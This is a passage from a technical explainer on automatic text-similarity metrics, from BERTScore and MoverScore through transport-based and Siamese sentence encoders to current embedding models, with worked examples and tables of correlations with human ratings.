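The network makes scoring slower, though not prohibitively. On a single graphics card, BERTScore took 15.6 seconds to score 2,998 translations, compared with 5.4 seconds for a standard BLEU program. The network also adds settings, such as which layer to use. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, each of which produces its own vector for every word. Zhang and colleagues got the best results from layer 9, and from layer 17 of the 24 in RoBERTa-large, a bigger network of the same family. The final layers did clearly worse. The researchers chose these layers using human ratings from 2016, so human grades helped to set BERTScore up,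 although it needs no graded examples to run.

Another drawback is that contextual vectors tend to point in similar directions. Even unrelated words have fairly high cosine similarities, so BERTScore values fall within a narrow range.

### BERTScore: the best match for each word

BERTScore splits both texts into tokens, which are whole words or, for rare words, pieces of words. It then computes the cosine s_ij between each candidate token i and each reference token j. Each token takes its best match in the other text, even if another token has already taken the same one. With m tokens in the candidate and n in the reference,

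Precision: P = (1/m) × Σ_i max_j s_ij

Recall: R = (1/n) × Σ_j max_i s_ij

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples has the reference "people like foreign cars" and the candidate "consumers prefer imported cars". Suppose the candidate leaves out "imported", and the cosines (made up here) are as follows:

| | people | like | foreign | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **consumers** | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
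| **prefer** | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| **cars** | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Recall averages the highest number in each column: (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.60 + 0.90)/4 = 0.775. Precision averages the highest number in each row: (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.90)/3 = 0.833. F1 is 0.803. Recall is lower because "foreign" no longer has a counterpart, so its best match is "cars", which is already the match for the other "cars".

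An optional step gives rare words more weight. The inverse document frequency (idf) of a token is −log of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it. If "people", "like" and "cars" each occur in a quarter of the references and "foreign" in a sixteenth, their idf values are 2, 2, 2 and 4 with logarithms to base 2. The base makes no difference, since it cancels in the weighted average. Recall becomes

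(2 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.80 + 4 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.90)/10 = 0.74

so missing the rare word now costs more. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this weighting helped clearly on image captions but only sometimes on translations.

The last step, also optional, makes the numbers easier to read. Zhang and colleagues made a million pairs of random sentences for each language and network, took the average score b of these unrelated pairs, and rescaled:

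R′ = (R − b)/(1 − b)

They did the same for precision and F1. One English-to-German system had a raw F1 of 0.867 and a rescaled F1 of 0.656, which implies a baseline of about 0.615. Rescaling never changes which of two systems scores higher, as long as both use the same baseline.

### BERTScore and human ratings in 2019

Zhang and colleagues' main test used the 2018 WMT data, with 149 translation systems and 14 combinations of language and direction. For individual sentences they reported Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that two scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. These are the results for translation into English:

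| From | Rated pairs | BLEU | BERTScore F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 78,000 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| Estonian | 57,000 | 0.285 | 0.397 |
| Chinese | 33,000 | 0.178 | 0.264 |
| Finnish | 16,000 | 0.154 | 0.296 |
| Russian | 10,000 | 0.228 | 0.353 |
| Turkish | 9,000 | 0.145 | 0.292 |
| Czech | 5,000 | 0.233 | 0.404 |

BERTScore won everywhere, but even its best figure leaves many pairs in the wrong order.

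BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU when scoring whole systems, because BLEU's Pearson correlation was already above 0.96 for six of the seven languages. The exception was Turkish, which had only five systems. BLEU's correlation there was 0.657, compared with 0.499 for BERTScore F1 and 0.826 for F1 with idf weights. The small change in weights shifted the correlation so much that the Turkish result is very weak evidence about BERTScore.

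On image captions, BERTScore recall matched human judgments far better than precision did. People had judged how often captions from twelve systems in a 2015 contest were at least as good as human ones. Recall correlated with these judgments at 0.888, F1 at 0.322 and precision at −0.105. BLEU, which is also based on precision, had a correlation of −0.019. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people want a caption to mention the main objects in the picture, and recall measures whether it does. On a set of shortened sentences, recall agreed best with ratings of preserved meaning (0.64) and precision with ratings of grammar (0.47). For translation, Zhang and colleagues recommend F1.

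### MoverScore: transport with contextual vectors

MoverScore goes back to the full transport problem and can move either single words or bigrams. A bigram's vector is the sum of its two words' vectors, each multiplied by the word's idf, and its weight is proportional to the sum of the two idf values. With the idf values above, the bigrams of "people like foreign cars" have totals of 4, 6 and 6, so "foreign cars" gets 6/16 of the weight. The cost of moving one bigram to another is the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

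Instead of picking one layer of BERT, Zhao and colleagues combine the last five. For every entry in the vector they take the average, the minimum and the maximum over the five layers, then join the three resulting vectors end to end. If a word's first entry is 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 in the five layers, the joined vector contains 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. All three are cases of the power mean,

((z₁^p + … + z_L^p)/L)^(1/p)

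with p equal to 1, −∞ and +∞. This came close to the accuracy of the best single layer without anyone having to find out which layer that was.

Zhao and colleagues compared the single-word version, with MNLI training, against human ratings on four tasks:

| Task | Material | MoverScore | BERTScore | Older metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 3,920 sentences | 0.743 | 0.719 | BLEU 0.481 |
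| News summaries, content covered | 57 systems on 48 topics | 0.760 | 0.750 | ROUGE-1 0.747 |
| Dialogue replies, informativeness | 202 inputs | 0.285 | 0.267 | BLEU-1 0.225 |
| Image captions | 12 systems | 0.813 | 0.809 | METEOR 0.606 |

The dialogue figures are Spearman correlations and the rest are Pearson. METEOR is an older metric that also counts synonyms from a list as matches. The BERTScore figure for captions is for recall and is lower than the 0.888 that Zhang and colleagues reported with a larger network.

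The gain over ROUGE on summaries was tiny. Zhao and colleagues think exact matching works well there because many systems copied sentences from the articles. On dialogue, no metric reached a moderate correlation. They suspect that contextual networks represent names and numbers poorly, and the replies, which were about things like hotels, contained many names and numbers.

### Best matches as a relaxed transport problem

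BERTScore and MoverScore look like different methods, but the first is a relaxed form of the second. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Text Generation Evaluation with Batch Centering and Tempered Word Mover Distance*, write both as the same maximization. Suppose that moving weight costs 1 − s_ij per unit instead of the Euclidean distance. Since the total weight is 1, the cheapest plan T_ij is the one that maximizes

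Σ_i Σ_j T_ij × s_ij

under WMD's outgoing and incoming constraints, with each candidate word weighing 1/m and each reference word 1/n.

Without the outgoing constraint, candidate words can send any amount, so each reference word receives its whole 1/n from the candidate word most similar to it. The total is (1/n) × Σ_j max_i s_ij, which is BERTScore recall. Dropping the incoming constraint instead gives precision. Both scores are therefore the relaxed distances that Kusner and colleagues used to speed up document search, but with cosines and contextual vectors. They kept the larger of the two distances, while BERTScore combines precision and recall into F1.

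In the example about cars, the full problem has a lower value than either relaxation. Each reference word needs 1/4 and each candidate word has to send away 1/3. After "people", "like" and "cars" have drawn from their obvious counterparts, every candidate word has 1/12 left over, and "foreign" has to take all three leftovers. The total is

(0.80 + 0.80 + 0.90)/4 + (0.40 + 0.30 + 0.60)/12 = 0.733

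compared with 0.775 for recall and 0.833 for precision.

The second constraint doesn't clearly make the metric better. MoverScore's lead of 0.743 to 0.719 may come from its MNLI training and combined layers instead. When Zhao and colleagues used the same layer of the same network for both methods, the results were almost level. For example, transport scored 0.651 and best matches 0.655 on Czech, and 0.686 and 0.681 on German. Zhang and colleagues then added MoverScore's other ingredients to BERTScore one at a time. With none of them, best matches scored higher than single-word transport on all seven languages, averaging 0.717 to 0.698. With all of them, the averages were 0.739 and 0.737.

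Chen, Belouadi and Eger later tested BERTScore and MoverScore again in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022). Eger was also one of MoverScore's inventors. On the 2017 data with plain BERT, both metrics averaged 0.718. Chen and colleagues could not reproduce MoverScore's published figures for Finnish and Latvian. Zhao and colleagues told them that they had preprocessed those two languages differently, which neither the paper nor the code recorded. With the released code, MoverScore averaged 0.737 instead of 0.743. Chen and colleagues also found that preprocessing, such as removing punctuation, can matter more than the choice between best matches and transport, especially in languages with many word endings.

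So for single sentences, the simpler method works almost as well. A plausible reason, suggested by Zhao and colleagues, is that each contextual vector already contains information about the rest of the sentence, so even crude word matching takes context into account.

### Moving whole sentences

In a longer text, a word from the first sentence of the candidate can match a word from an unrelated passage near the end of the reference. Clark, Celikyilmaz and Smith (2019), in *Sentence Mover's Similarity*, therefore moved whole sentences. They represent each sentence by the average of its word vectors and give it a weight equal to its share of the words in the text. The linear program is the same as in WMD, and the similarity is

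SMS = e^(−distance)

so identical texts score 1. If both texts have only one sentence, the distance is the one between two averages, which is the centroid distance again. SMS is then blind to word order when the word vectors are fixed.

A second version, S+WMS, moves words and sentences together, giving each group half the total weight. Clark and colleagues illustrate it with "The children eat lunch and play in the park" and "The family is on a picnic. They have fun." Removing stop words leaves "family", "picnic" and "fun" in the second text. Each of these words has a weight of 1/6, the text's first sentence has 2/6 and its second has 1/6. A sentence can be matched to a single word, and the plan with the lowest average distance links "They have fun" with "play". The score is 0.00513, which corresponds to an average distance of 5.27.

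Clark and colleagues took two sets of texts with human grades. One consisted of 2,085 news summaries by four neural systems, with an average of 3.4 sentences, and the other of 1,088 school essays averaging 7.5 sentences. For the essays, the reference was a top-scoring sample answer. The table gives Spearman correlations with fixed word vectors:

| Metric | Summaries | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.117 | 0.441 |
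| Words only (WMS) | 0.180 | 0.429 |
| Sentences only (SMS) | **0.258** | 0.457 |
| Both (S+WMS) | 0.214 | **0.488** |

All three transport metrics were significantly better than ROUGE-L on the summaries, but on the essays only S+WMS was. Contextual vectors from ELMo made no significant difference, perhaps because averaging the word vectors in a sentence removes much of what context adds. A correlation of 0.258 is weak. One summary that SMS ranked in the top quarter stated that six police officers had been suspended with pay, but in the reference they were suspended without pay. Clark and colleagues, who also used SMS as a reward for training a summarizer, advise against replacing human evaluation with these metrics.

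Zhao and colleagues found the opposite ranking in their own tests. On translations, their sentence-moving version averaged 0.667, compared with 0.743 for the word-moving version. But moving sentences can help only when a text has several of them. Each translation was a single sentence, so there was nothing to transport and the method just compared two summed vectors.

Later attempts to match sentences had mixed results. *DocAsRef* (2022) reports that a sentence-level BERTScore failed and depended heavily on the choice of network. *SMART* (2022) was more successful when it instead scored each pair of sentences with existing metrics such as BLEURT, a network that learns from human ratings. Its advantage over ROUGE was greatest on long summaries. *Document-Level Text Generation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that transport suits documents because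 it still works when a translator has reordered sentences or merged two into one. *Measuring What is Repeated and Novel in Earnings Disclosures Using Optimal Transport* (2026) uses transport rather than best matches to compare paragraphs, since several paragraphs in one document may correspond to the same point in the other.

### Tempered transport and centered vectors

An exact transport plan is brittle. *ColNanoVDR* (2026), a paper on document search, notes that it uses few of the possible links and can jump to a different set after a small change in the embeddings. Chen, Ding and colleagues soften it by adding an entropy term, which rewards plans that spread the weight. Tempered WMD maximizes

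Σ_i Σ_j T_ij × s_ij − τ × Σ_i Σ_j T_ij × log T_ij

under both constraints. The temperature τ sets the balance. At 0 the result is ordinary transport, and a high temperature spreads each word's weight almost evenly.

The entropy term also makes the problem easier to solve. The Sinkhorn algorithm starts by giving each pair of words the value e^(s_ij/τ). It scales these values so that every candidate word sends exactly its weight, then scales them again so that every reference word receives exactly its weight. The second scaling slightly changes the totals set by the first, so the algorithm normally repeats both until all the totals are correct. Each round takes time proportional to the square of the text length, while the time for exact transport grows faster than the cube.

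Chen, Ding and colleagues found that one round was enough and that further rounds usually lowered the correlation with human ratings. The cars example suggests that this is because one round is a compromise between best matching and exact transport. Best matching would take all the weight for "foreign" from "cars", while exact transport takes a third each from "cars", "consumers" and "prefer". With τ = 0.1, one round takes 66% from "cars", 24% from "consumers" and 9% from "prefer".

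Their other change is to subtract the average vector of all the words in the batch of texts before computing cosines, because contextual vectors tend to point the same way. Suppose two words have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), and the average is (5, 0). Their cosine is 24/26 = 0.92, but subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1. On 12,544 sentence pairs, this centering raised the Pearson correlation with human similarity scores by an average of 0.034 across four metrics and four networks.

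The next table shows both changes on the 3,920 translations from 2017, with RoBERTa-large:

| Method | Original vectors | Centered vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Best matches (BERTScore recall) | 0.726 | 0.750 |
| Exact transport (as in MoverScore) | 0.739 | 0.745 |
| Tempered transport | 0.749 | **0.771** |

On the larger but noisier 2018 data, with 138,188 pairs, tempered transport with centering reached 0.458, compared with 0.447 and 0.438 for the other two methods. These comparisons somewhat overstate its lead, because BERTScore usually does better with F1 than with recall on translations. Chen, Ding and colleagues report that the lead shrinks when every method uses F1.

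### Missing, added and repeated content

The cars example shows how the two kinds of matching respond to changes in content. The second row below swaps the candidate and reference, so the candidate has an extra word instead of a missing one. In the third row, the short candidate contains "consumers" three times, each with the same vector.

| Candidate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
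| "consumers prefer cars" (word missing) | 0.775 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.733 |
| "people like foreign cars" (word added) | 0.833 | 0.775 | 0.803 | 0.733 |
| "consumers consumers consumers prefer cars" | 0.775 | 0.820 | 0.797 | 0.680 |

Recall and precision together show whether content is missing or added. F1 and the transport score are the same in both cases, so reporting only one of them hides the difference. Repetition barely affects F1, because a word can be matched any number of times, but it lowers the transport score, because every copy must be matched to something in the other text.

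Copies of a repeated word have different contextual vectors, and in practice BERTScore does react to repetition. *DEMETR* (2022), a collection of translations with deliberate errors, shows that BERTScore is more sensitive to a repeated word than to an added word that critically changes the meaning. This is probably because a repeated word changes its neighbors' vectors more than a fluent addition does.

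The effect of repetition on Sentence Mover's Similarity depends on whether the metric compares sentences, words or both. When Clark and colleagues repeated some phrases in a human summary, the sentence-only version (SMS) fell by 11%, the combined version (S+WMS) by 5% and the word-only version by 1%. Rearranging the clauses within each sentence lowered ROUGE-L by 20% and left the other three unchanged. Suppose a candidate contains both sentences of a two-sentence reference plus one extra, all equally long. SMS then has to move a third of the candidate's weight from the extra sentence to the other two, so the total distance is a third of the average distance between the extra sentence and those two. Leaving out one of three reference sentences gives the same result, because the distance is symmetric.

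BERTScore is more sensitive than BLEU to which words are missing. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) replaced every "a" in a set of image captions, which lowered BLEU by 53.8% and BERTScore by 12.9%. Replacing content words instead, in the same proportion, lowered BERTScore further, from 0.480 to 0.413.

But BERTScore depends on length. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) rewrote summaries to be progressively longer without changing their content. BERTScore fell steadily, with a correlation of −1.0 between length and score, as did the word-overlap metrics, although a metric of meaning should hardly change. In another test, the paper appended unrelated sentences, which should lower the score. ROUGE and BLEU fell reliably, but the metrics that researchers most often recommend as "content-aware" alternatives to ROUGE were the least reliable at detecting the irrelevant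 text.

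## Siamese encoders: one vector for each sentence

BERTScore and Word Mover's Distance compare two texts by pairing up their words. A Siamese encoder instead condenses each sentence into a single vector and compares the two vectors. One neural network processes both sentences with the same weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Training sets those weights so that the distance between the vectors reflects how similar the sentences are. The design predates its use on sentences. Ranasinghe, Orăsan and Mitkov (2019), in *Semantic Textual Similarity with Siamese Neural Networks*, mention a 1993 system for verifying signatures and a later one for faces.

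Sentences vary in length, but a distance calculation needs two vectors of the same size. *Siamese Recurrent Architectures for Learning Sentence Similarity* (Mueller and Thyagarajan, 2016) handles this with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sentence one word at a time.

### Reading a sentence into 50 numbers

Between words, the LSTM keeps two lists of numbers, a memory c and a hidden state h. In Mueller and Thyagarajan's model each has 50 entries. Word t arrives as a word2vec vector x_t of 300 numbers, and the network computes

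Input gate: i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_(t−1) + b_i)

Proposed content: c̃_t = tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_(t−1) + b_c)

New memory: c_t = i_t × c̃_t + f_t × c_(t−1)

New hidden state: h_t = o_t × tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f_t and the output gate o_t use the same formula as the input gate, but with their own weights. Training sets all the matrices W and U and the vectors b. The function σ maps every number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and × multiplies entry by entry.

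Suppose one entry of the memory is 0.8, the candidate value from the next word is −0.4, and the input gate is 0.5. If the forget gate is 0.9, most of the old value remains, and the new entry is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.52. If the forget gate is 0.1, the new entry is −0.12, and the earlier words hardly influence it.

Each gate depends on the previous hidden state, which depends on all the earlier words, so the same word can have a different effect in a different position. "The President greets the press" and "The press greets the President" will normally end in different hidden states, although the averages of their word vectors are identical. The hidden state after the last word is the sentence vector, so the model has only 50 numbers between −1 and 1 to represent the whole sentence.

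### What sharing the weights achieves

A Siamese encoder uses the same weights for the candidate and the reference, so each position has the same meaning in both vectors. If two separately trained networks encoded them, the third number might reflect negation in one vector and something else in the other, and subtracting the vectors would be meaningless. Shared weights also give an exact copy of the reference the same vector as the reference, so the copy always receives the highest possible score.

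Sharing also halves the number of weights. Each of the four sets of weights in this LSTM contains 50 × 300 + 50 × 50 + 50 = 17,550 numbers, for a total of 70,200, while two separate networks would have 140,400. Ranasinghe and colleagues point out that a network with fewer weights needs less training data and is less likely to memorize it. Needing less data helps because people have to rate the training pairs by hand. Mueller and Thyagarajan think that separate weights may suit search engines better, since queries and documents differ in style.

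### From distance to similarity

For sentence vectors u and v, the similarity is

exp(−(|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …))

The sum in the inner brackets is the L1, or Manhattan, distance, which gave the model its name, MaLSTM. For example, if the vectors for "He is smart" and "A truly wise man" had only three numbers each, (0.30, −0.20, 0.50) and (0.25, −0.05, 0.40), the distance would be 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.30, and the similarity would be e^(−0.30) ≈ 0.74.

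Training compares the predicted similarity, here 0.74, with a human rating y from 1 to 5, rescaled to (y − 1)/4. If people rated the pair 4.2, the target is 0.80 and the squared error is (0.74 − 0.80)² = 0.0036. Training then changes the weights slightly to move the two vectors closer together, towards the distance of 0.22 that corresponds to a similarity of 0.80.

Early in training, the network may place two quite different sentences at almost the same point. With Euclidean distance, the gradient, which indicates how to change the weights, then nearly vanishes, so the mistake persists. Cosine similarity worked almost as well as Manhattan distance in Mueller and Thyagarajan's tests.

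Because five thousand rated pairs are few for a network of this size, Mueller and Thyagarajan made 10,022 more by replacing random words with synonyms, and first trained the network on sentence pairs from a 2013 competition. After training, they fitted a curve that converts the raw similarities into ratings.

### SICK and the 2016 results

The ratings came from SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a set of about 10,000 English sentence pairs. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues built it from captions of photographs and video clips (*SemEval-2014 Task 1*, 2014). They simplified each caption and then wrote variants of it. For example, "The turtle is following the fish" became "The turtle is following the red fish", "The turtle isn't following the fish" and "The fish is following the turtle". Ten people rated how related the two sentences in each pair were, and the average rating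 became the target.

| System | Pearson correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.63 |
| Winner of the 2014 competition | 0.828 |
| Convolutional network (2015) | 0.869 |
| MaLSTM, as published | 0.882 |
| MaLSTM, public version | 0.850 |
| MaLSTM, retrained by Ranasinghe and colleagues | 0.883 |
| The same design with a GRU | 0.890 |

Much of the MaLSTM's lead came from its training data. The correlation fell by 0.04 without the synonym replacements, by 0.02 without the pre-training and by 0.01 without the fitted curve. Either of the first two drops alone would have put it behind the convolutional network. Mueller and Thyagarajan say that the comparison is between whole systems with different extra data and features, so it is not a fair test of the learning methods.

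The figure for the public version comes from Linhares Pontes, Huet and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting the Semantic Textual Similarity with Siamese CNN and LSTM*, who ran the released code and could not reproduce the published result. They also split the data differently, testing on 3,000 pairs instead of 4,927, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable. Ranasinghe and colleagues matched the original result with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and did slightly better with a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They report only the best result for each design, so their figures are probably a little high. A correlation of 0.88 therefore seems attainable, but small changes in training can move the correlation by as much as the gap between competing systems.

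Sensitivity to word order also caused a new kind of error. SICK contains many pairs in which one sentence is the passive form of the other, such as "The woman is riding the elephant" and "The elephant is being ridden by the woman". People rated this pair 4.8 out of 5. The LSTM in Ranasinghe and colleagues' comparison gave it a similarity of 0.22, equivalent to a rating of 1.9, and the GRU gave it 0.59. Word Mover's Distance ignores word order, so it would score this pair as similar.

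### "Nobody is pouring"

Mueller and Thyagarajan show four test pairs that had been hard for skip-thought, an earlier encoder that learns by predicting the sentences before and after the one it encodes:

| Sentence pair (paraphrased) | People | Skip-thought | MaLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little girl looks at a woman in costume / A young girl does the same | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Nobody pours ingredients into a pot / Someone pours them in | 3.5 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
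| A person does motorcycle tricks / The performer tricks someone who is on a motorcycle | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Someone pours ingredients into a pot / A man takes vegetables out of one | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The MaLSTM's scores are close to the human ratings on all four pairs. It can give a fairly low score to sentences that use similar words to describe different events, as it did with the motorcycle pair. But the sentences in the second pair contradict each other, and both the people and the model rated that pair well above the last two.

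This is not a mistake by the raters. Marelli and colleagues asked how related the meanings were, and two sentences about pouring ingredients into a pot are closely related even if only one can be true. The same pattern runs through the whole test set, whose pairs also carry labels for entailment, contradiction and neither:

| Relation | Pairs | Rated 1–2 | Rated 2–3 | Rated 3–4 | Rated 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
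| Entailment | 1,404 | 1 | 0 | 65 | 1,338 |
| Contradiction | 712 | 0 | 59 | 496 | 157 |
| Neither | 2,790 | 451 | 615 | 1,398 | 326 |

About 92% of the contradictions are rated at least 3, and none is in the lowest range. Among the pairs rated 4 or more, roughly one in twelve is a contradiction. An encoder that learns these ratings well has to give contradictions fairly high scores. If it were used as a metric and the reference were "Someone is pouring ingredients into a pot", a candidate that denied the event would score higher than one about removing vegetables.

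The network can represent negation, so the limitation comes from the training target. Mueller and Thyagarajan found that one of the network's 50 numbers separates sentences with words like "no" and "not" from all others. A gap of 2 in that number, the widest possible, would by itself reduce the similarity to e^(−2) = 0.14. But a rating of 3.5 corresponds to a target similarity of 0.625, or a total distance of only 0.47, so training keeps the gap small.

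A separate classifier can recover more from the same vectors. Without retraining the encoder, Mueller and Thyagarajan trained one to sort the pairs into entailment, contradiction and neither. It was right 84.2% of the time, close to the 84.6% of the best 2014 system. This result is less impressive because the way Marelli and colleagues wrote the contradictions made them easy to spot. One team in the competition could find 86.4% of them just by checking for negative words. Controlled tests of negation avoid this problem.

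### Word averaging outside the training domain

SICK's training and test sentences come from the same source and share a simple style. A metric for generated text has to work on sentences unlike its training data, and the LSTM at first did badly on such sentences.

Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Universal Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, trained several encoders on about three million pairs of short phrases from the Paraphrase Database, an automatically built collection of paraphrases. Training pushed the cosine of each pair above the cosine with an unrelated phrase by a fixed margin. The simplest encoder just averaged the word vectors, and training changed the vectors themselves so that paraphrases ended up with similar averages. Wieting and colleagues then tested the encoders on held-out phrases and on 22 sets of sentence pairs, including news, tweets, forum posts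 and captions. The right-hand column averages their results for the 22 sets:

| Encoder | Held-out phrases (Spearman) | 22 other datasets (Pearson) |
|---|---|---|
| Word averaging, trained | 0.600 | 0.657 |
| LSTM without output gate | 0.613 | 0.557 |
| LSTM with output gate | 0.609 | 0.492 |
| Averaged GloVe vectors, no training on pairs | 0.448 | 0.507 |

Averaging did much better than the LSTMs on everything except phrases like those in the training data, where the LSTMs were slightly ahead. On the other datasets, it led the best LSTM by 0.10, which is a fairer figure than the 0.165 that Wieting and colleagues report. Their figure compares averaging with the LSTM that has an output gate, and the LSTM without one did better on these datasets.

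They ruled out two obvious explanations. The LSTMs also did worse on the shortest test pairs, so the jump from phrases to sentences could not fully explain their poor results. All the models fitted the training data about equally well, so the LSTMs had not memorized more of it.

Two years later, Wieting and Gimpel (2017), in *Revisiting Recurrent Networks for Paraphrastic Sentence Embeddings*, managed to reverse the result. They replaced the phrases with 167,689 pairs of whole sentences, each matching a sentence from Wikipedia with one from its edition in simple English. The table gives average Pearson correlations on the same 22 datasets:

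| Training | Word averaging | LSTM, last hidden state | LSTM, average of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase pairs | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.642 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.684 | 0.593 | 0.675 |
| Sentence pairs, with dropout and scrambling | 0.683 (dropout only) | 0.684 | **0.686** |

Better data alone reduced the LSTM's deficit from 0.135 to 0.091. The LSTM overtook word averaging only with the addition of dropout, which randomly blanks out parts of the input during training, and scrambling, which shuffles the words of some training pairs. Its best version, which also averaged the hidden states instead of using only the last, led by only 0.002. Scrambling and averaging the hidden states both make an LSTM behave more like word averaging.

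When Wieting and Gimpel trained directly on SICK's ratings, averaging still scored higher than the best LSTM, 0.852 to 0.844. In the 2015 experiments, averaging had reached 0.864 on SICK, within 0.02 of the MaLSTM's published figure. The two studies used different word vectors and different ways of comparing sentences, but good word vectors and extra training pairs probably account for more of the MaLSTM's success than its treatment of word order does.

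The LSTM did better than averaging when the test pairs resembled candidates and references. On three datasets that compare machine translations with reference translations, its correlations were 0.512, 0.680 and 0.407, against 0.475, 0.582 and 0.380 for averaging. It also did better on dictionary definitions, where sentences with opposite meanings often share most of their words. For example, human raters gave "The act of preserving or protecting something" and "the act of decreasing or reducing something" a score of only 0.4 out of 5.

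Each method also had its own typical mistakes. Averaging gave a similarity score of 4.13 out of 5 to a sentence about a lamb looking at the camera and one about a cat doing the same, while people gave the pair 0.8. The LSTM tended to overrate pairs with the same grammatical pattern. It gave 3.44 to "two birds interacting in the grass" and "two dogs play with each other outdoors", which people scored at 0.2.

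### Sentence-BERT

BERT, the contextual network behind BERTScore, soon replaced the LSTM. BERT usually compares two sentences as a cross-encoder, processing them together so that each word's representation can depend on every word of the other sentence. This is accurate, but each pair needs its own run. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, calculated that finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences takes 49,995,000 runs, or about 65 hours. A Siamese encoder needs only 10,000 runs, one per sentence, and takes about 5 seconds. In evaluation, a developer can encode the references once and reuse the vectors for every new version of a system.

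Sentence-BERT runs BERT on each sentence separately and averages the output vectors of all the words. This average is a poor sentence vector until further training improves it. The table gives Spearman correlations between cosine similarity and human ratings, with no training on the ratings themselves:

| Sentence vector | Average of seven test sets | SICK |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, special first token | 0.292 | 0.426 |
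| BERT, average of words | 0.548 | 0.584 |
| GloVe, average of words | 0.613 | 0.538 |
| InferSent (Siamese LSTM) | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Sentence-BERT | **0.749** | **0.729** |

The further training used about a million sentence pairs from MNLI and a similar collection called SNLI, with labels for entailment, contradiction or neither. From the two sentence vectors u and v, a small classifier predicts the label:

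softmax(W × (u, v, |u − v|))

Here (u, v, |u − v|) joins the three vectors end to end, and softmax turns the three resulting scores into probabilities. Training adjusts both W and BERT. Afterwards, Sentence-BERT drops the classifier and compares u and v by cosine similarity. Training took less than 20 minutes because BERT had already been trained on ordinary text. InferSent was trained on the same two collections, so most of Sentence-BERT's lead over it probably comes from starting with BERT.

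The labels separate contradictions from paraphrases, which SICK's ratings do not. But the classifier can use any pattern in the vectors to tell them apart, and the formula does not require contradictory sentences to have a low cosine similarity.

Encoding each sentence separately makes similarity scores less accurate. On a standard similarity test for which both models had training data, the cross-encoder scored 0.883 and Sentence-BERT 0.854. Reimers and Gurevych also compared arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, counting two arguments as similar only if they made the same claim for the same reason. With all three topics in the training data, the models were almost level, at 0.748 and 0.741. When the test topic was new, the cross-encoder fell to 0.572 and Sentence-BERT to 0.507, a wider gap than on the standard test.

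### Current embedding models

The strongest encoders in 2026 are large language models trained further on pairs of texts. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto et al., 2026) describes the standard training as two stages. The first uses a very large number of loosely matched pairs. The second uses cleaner pairs and triplets, many of them from inference data, search queries with relevant passages, duplicate questions, and questions with answers.

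Both stages use a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For each sentence, let s₊ be the cosine with its partner, and let s_j run over the cosines with the partner and all the negatives (sentences that should not match). The loss is

−log(e^(s₊/τ) / Σ_j e^(s_j/τ))

where τ is a small constant. With τ = 0.1, a partner at 0.8 and negatives at 0.6 and 0.2, the fraction is 2981/(2981 + 403 + 7) = 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. The negative at 0.6 counts about 55 times as much as the one at 0.2. In the first stage, the partners of the other sentences in the batch serve as negatives, and Okada and colleagues used batches of 4,096. The second stage adds hard negatives, which resemble the sentence but should not match it. In triplets made from inference data, the hard negative is typically a contradiction, so this training pushes apart the kind of pair that SICK's ratings keep together. The question-and-answer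 pairs, on the other hand, teach the model to place texts close together when one is relevant to the other, even if they don't say the same thing.

Okada and colleagues also tested whether language models make better encoders because of their design. They built a BERT-style network and a language model, each with a billion weights, and trained both from scratch on the same amount of text. For the training on pairs, they let each word in the language model draw on the words after it as well as those before it, and averaged each network's output vectors into one. On English similarity tests, the BERT-style network scored 0.767 and the language model 0.755. A language model that had already learned from about 10 trillion tokens scored 0.798 after the same training on pairs. The advantage of language models therefore comes mostly from their earlier training.

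Even so, a language model needs contrastive training on the pairs. In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026), a one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 0.471 on nine similarity tests before contrastive training and 0.641 afterwards. Four variants with different earlier training started between 0.415 and 0.483 and finished within 0.003 of 0.641. Two of them had been trained on deliberately wrong synonyms.

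The vectors have also grown since the MaLSTM, which used 50 numbers. Google's *Gemini Embedding 2 model* page lists sizes from 128 to 3,072 numbers and a text limit of 8,192 tokens. The model places images, video and audio in the same space as text, according to the company's announcement, *Gemini Embedding 2*.

El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models that were prompted with both sentences and asked to rate their similarity. SICK is one of the ten similarity tasks in their benchmark. A model that gave every contradiction the lowest score would lose points on it, because people did not rate contradictions that way.

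The next table gives average Spearman correlations on these ten tasks, and the cost of running the full benchmark of 37 tasks:

| Model | Parameters | Similarity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 4.0 billion | 0.888 | $0.07 |
| Octen-8B | 7.6 billion | 0.887 | $0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | not public | 0.885 | $154 |
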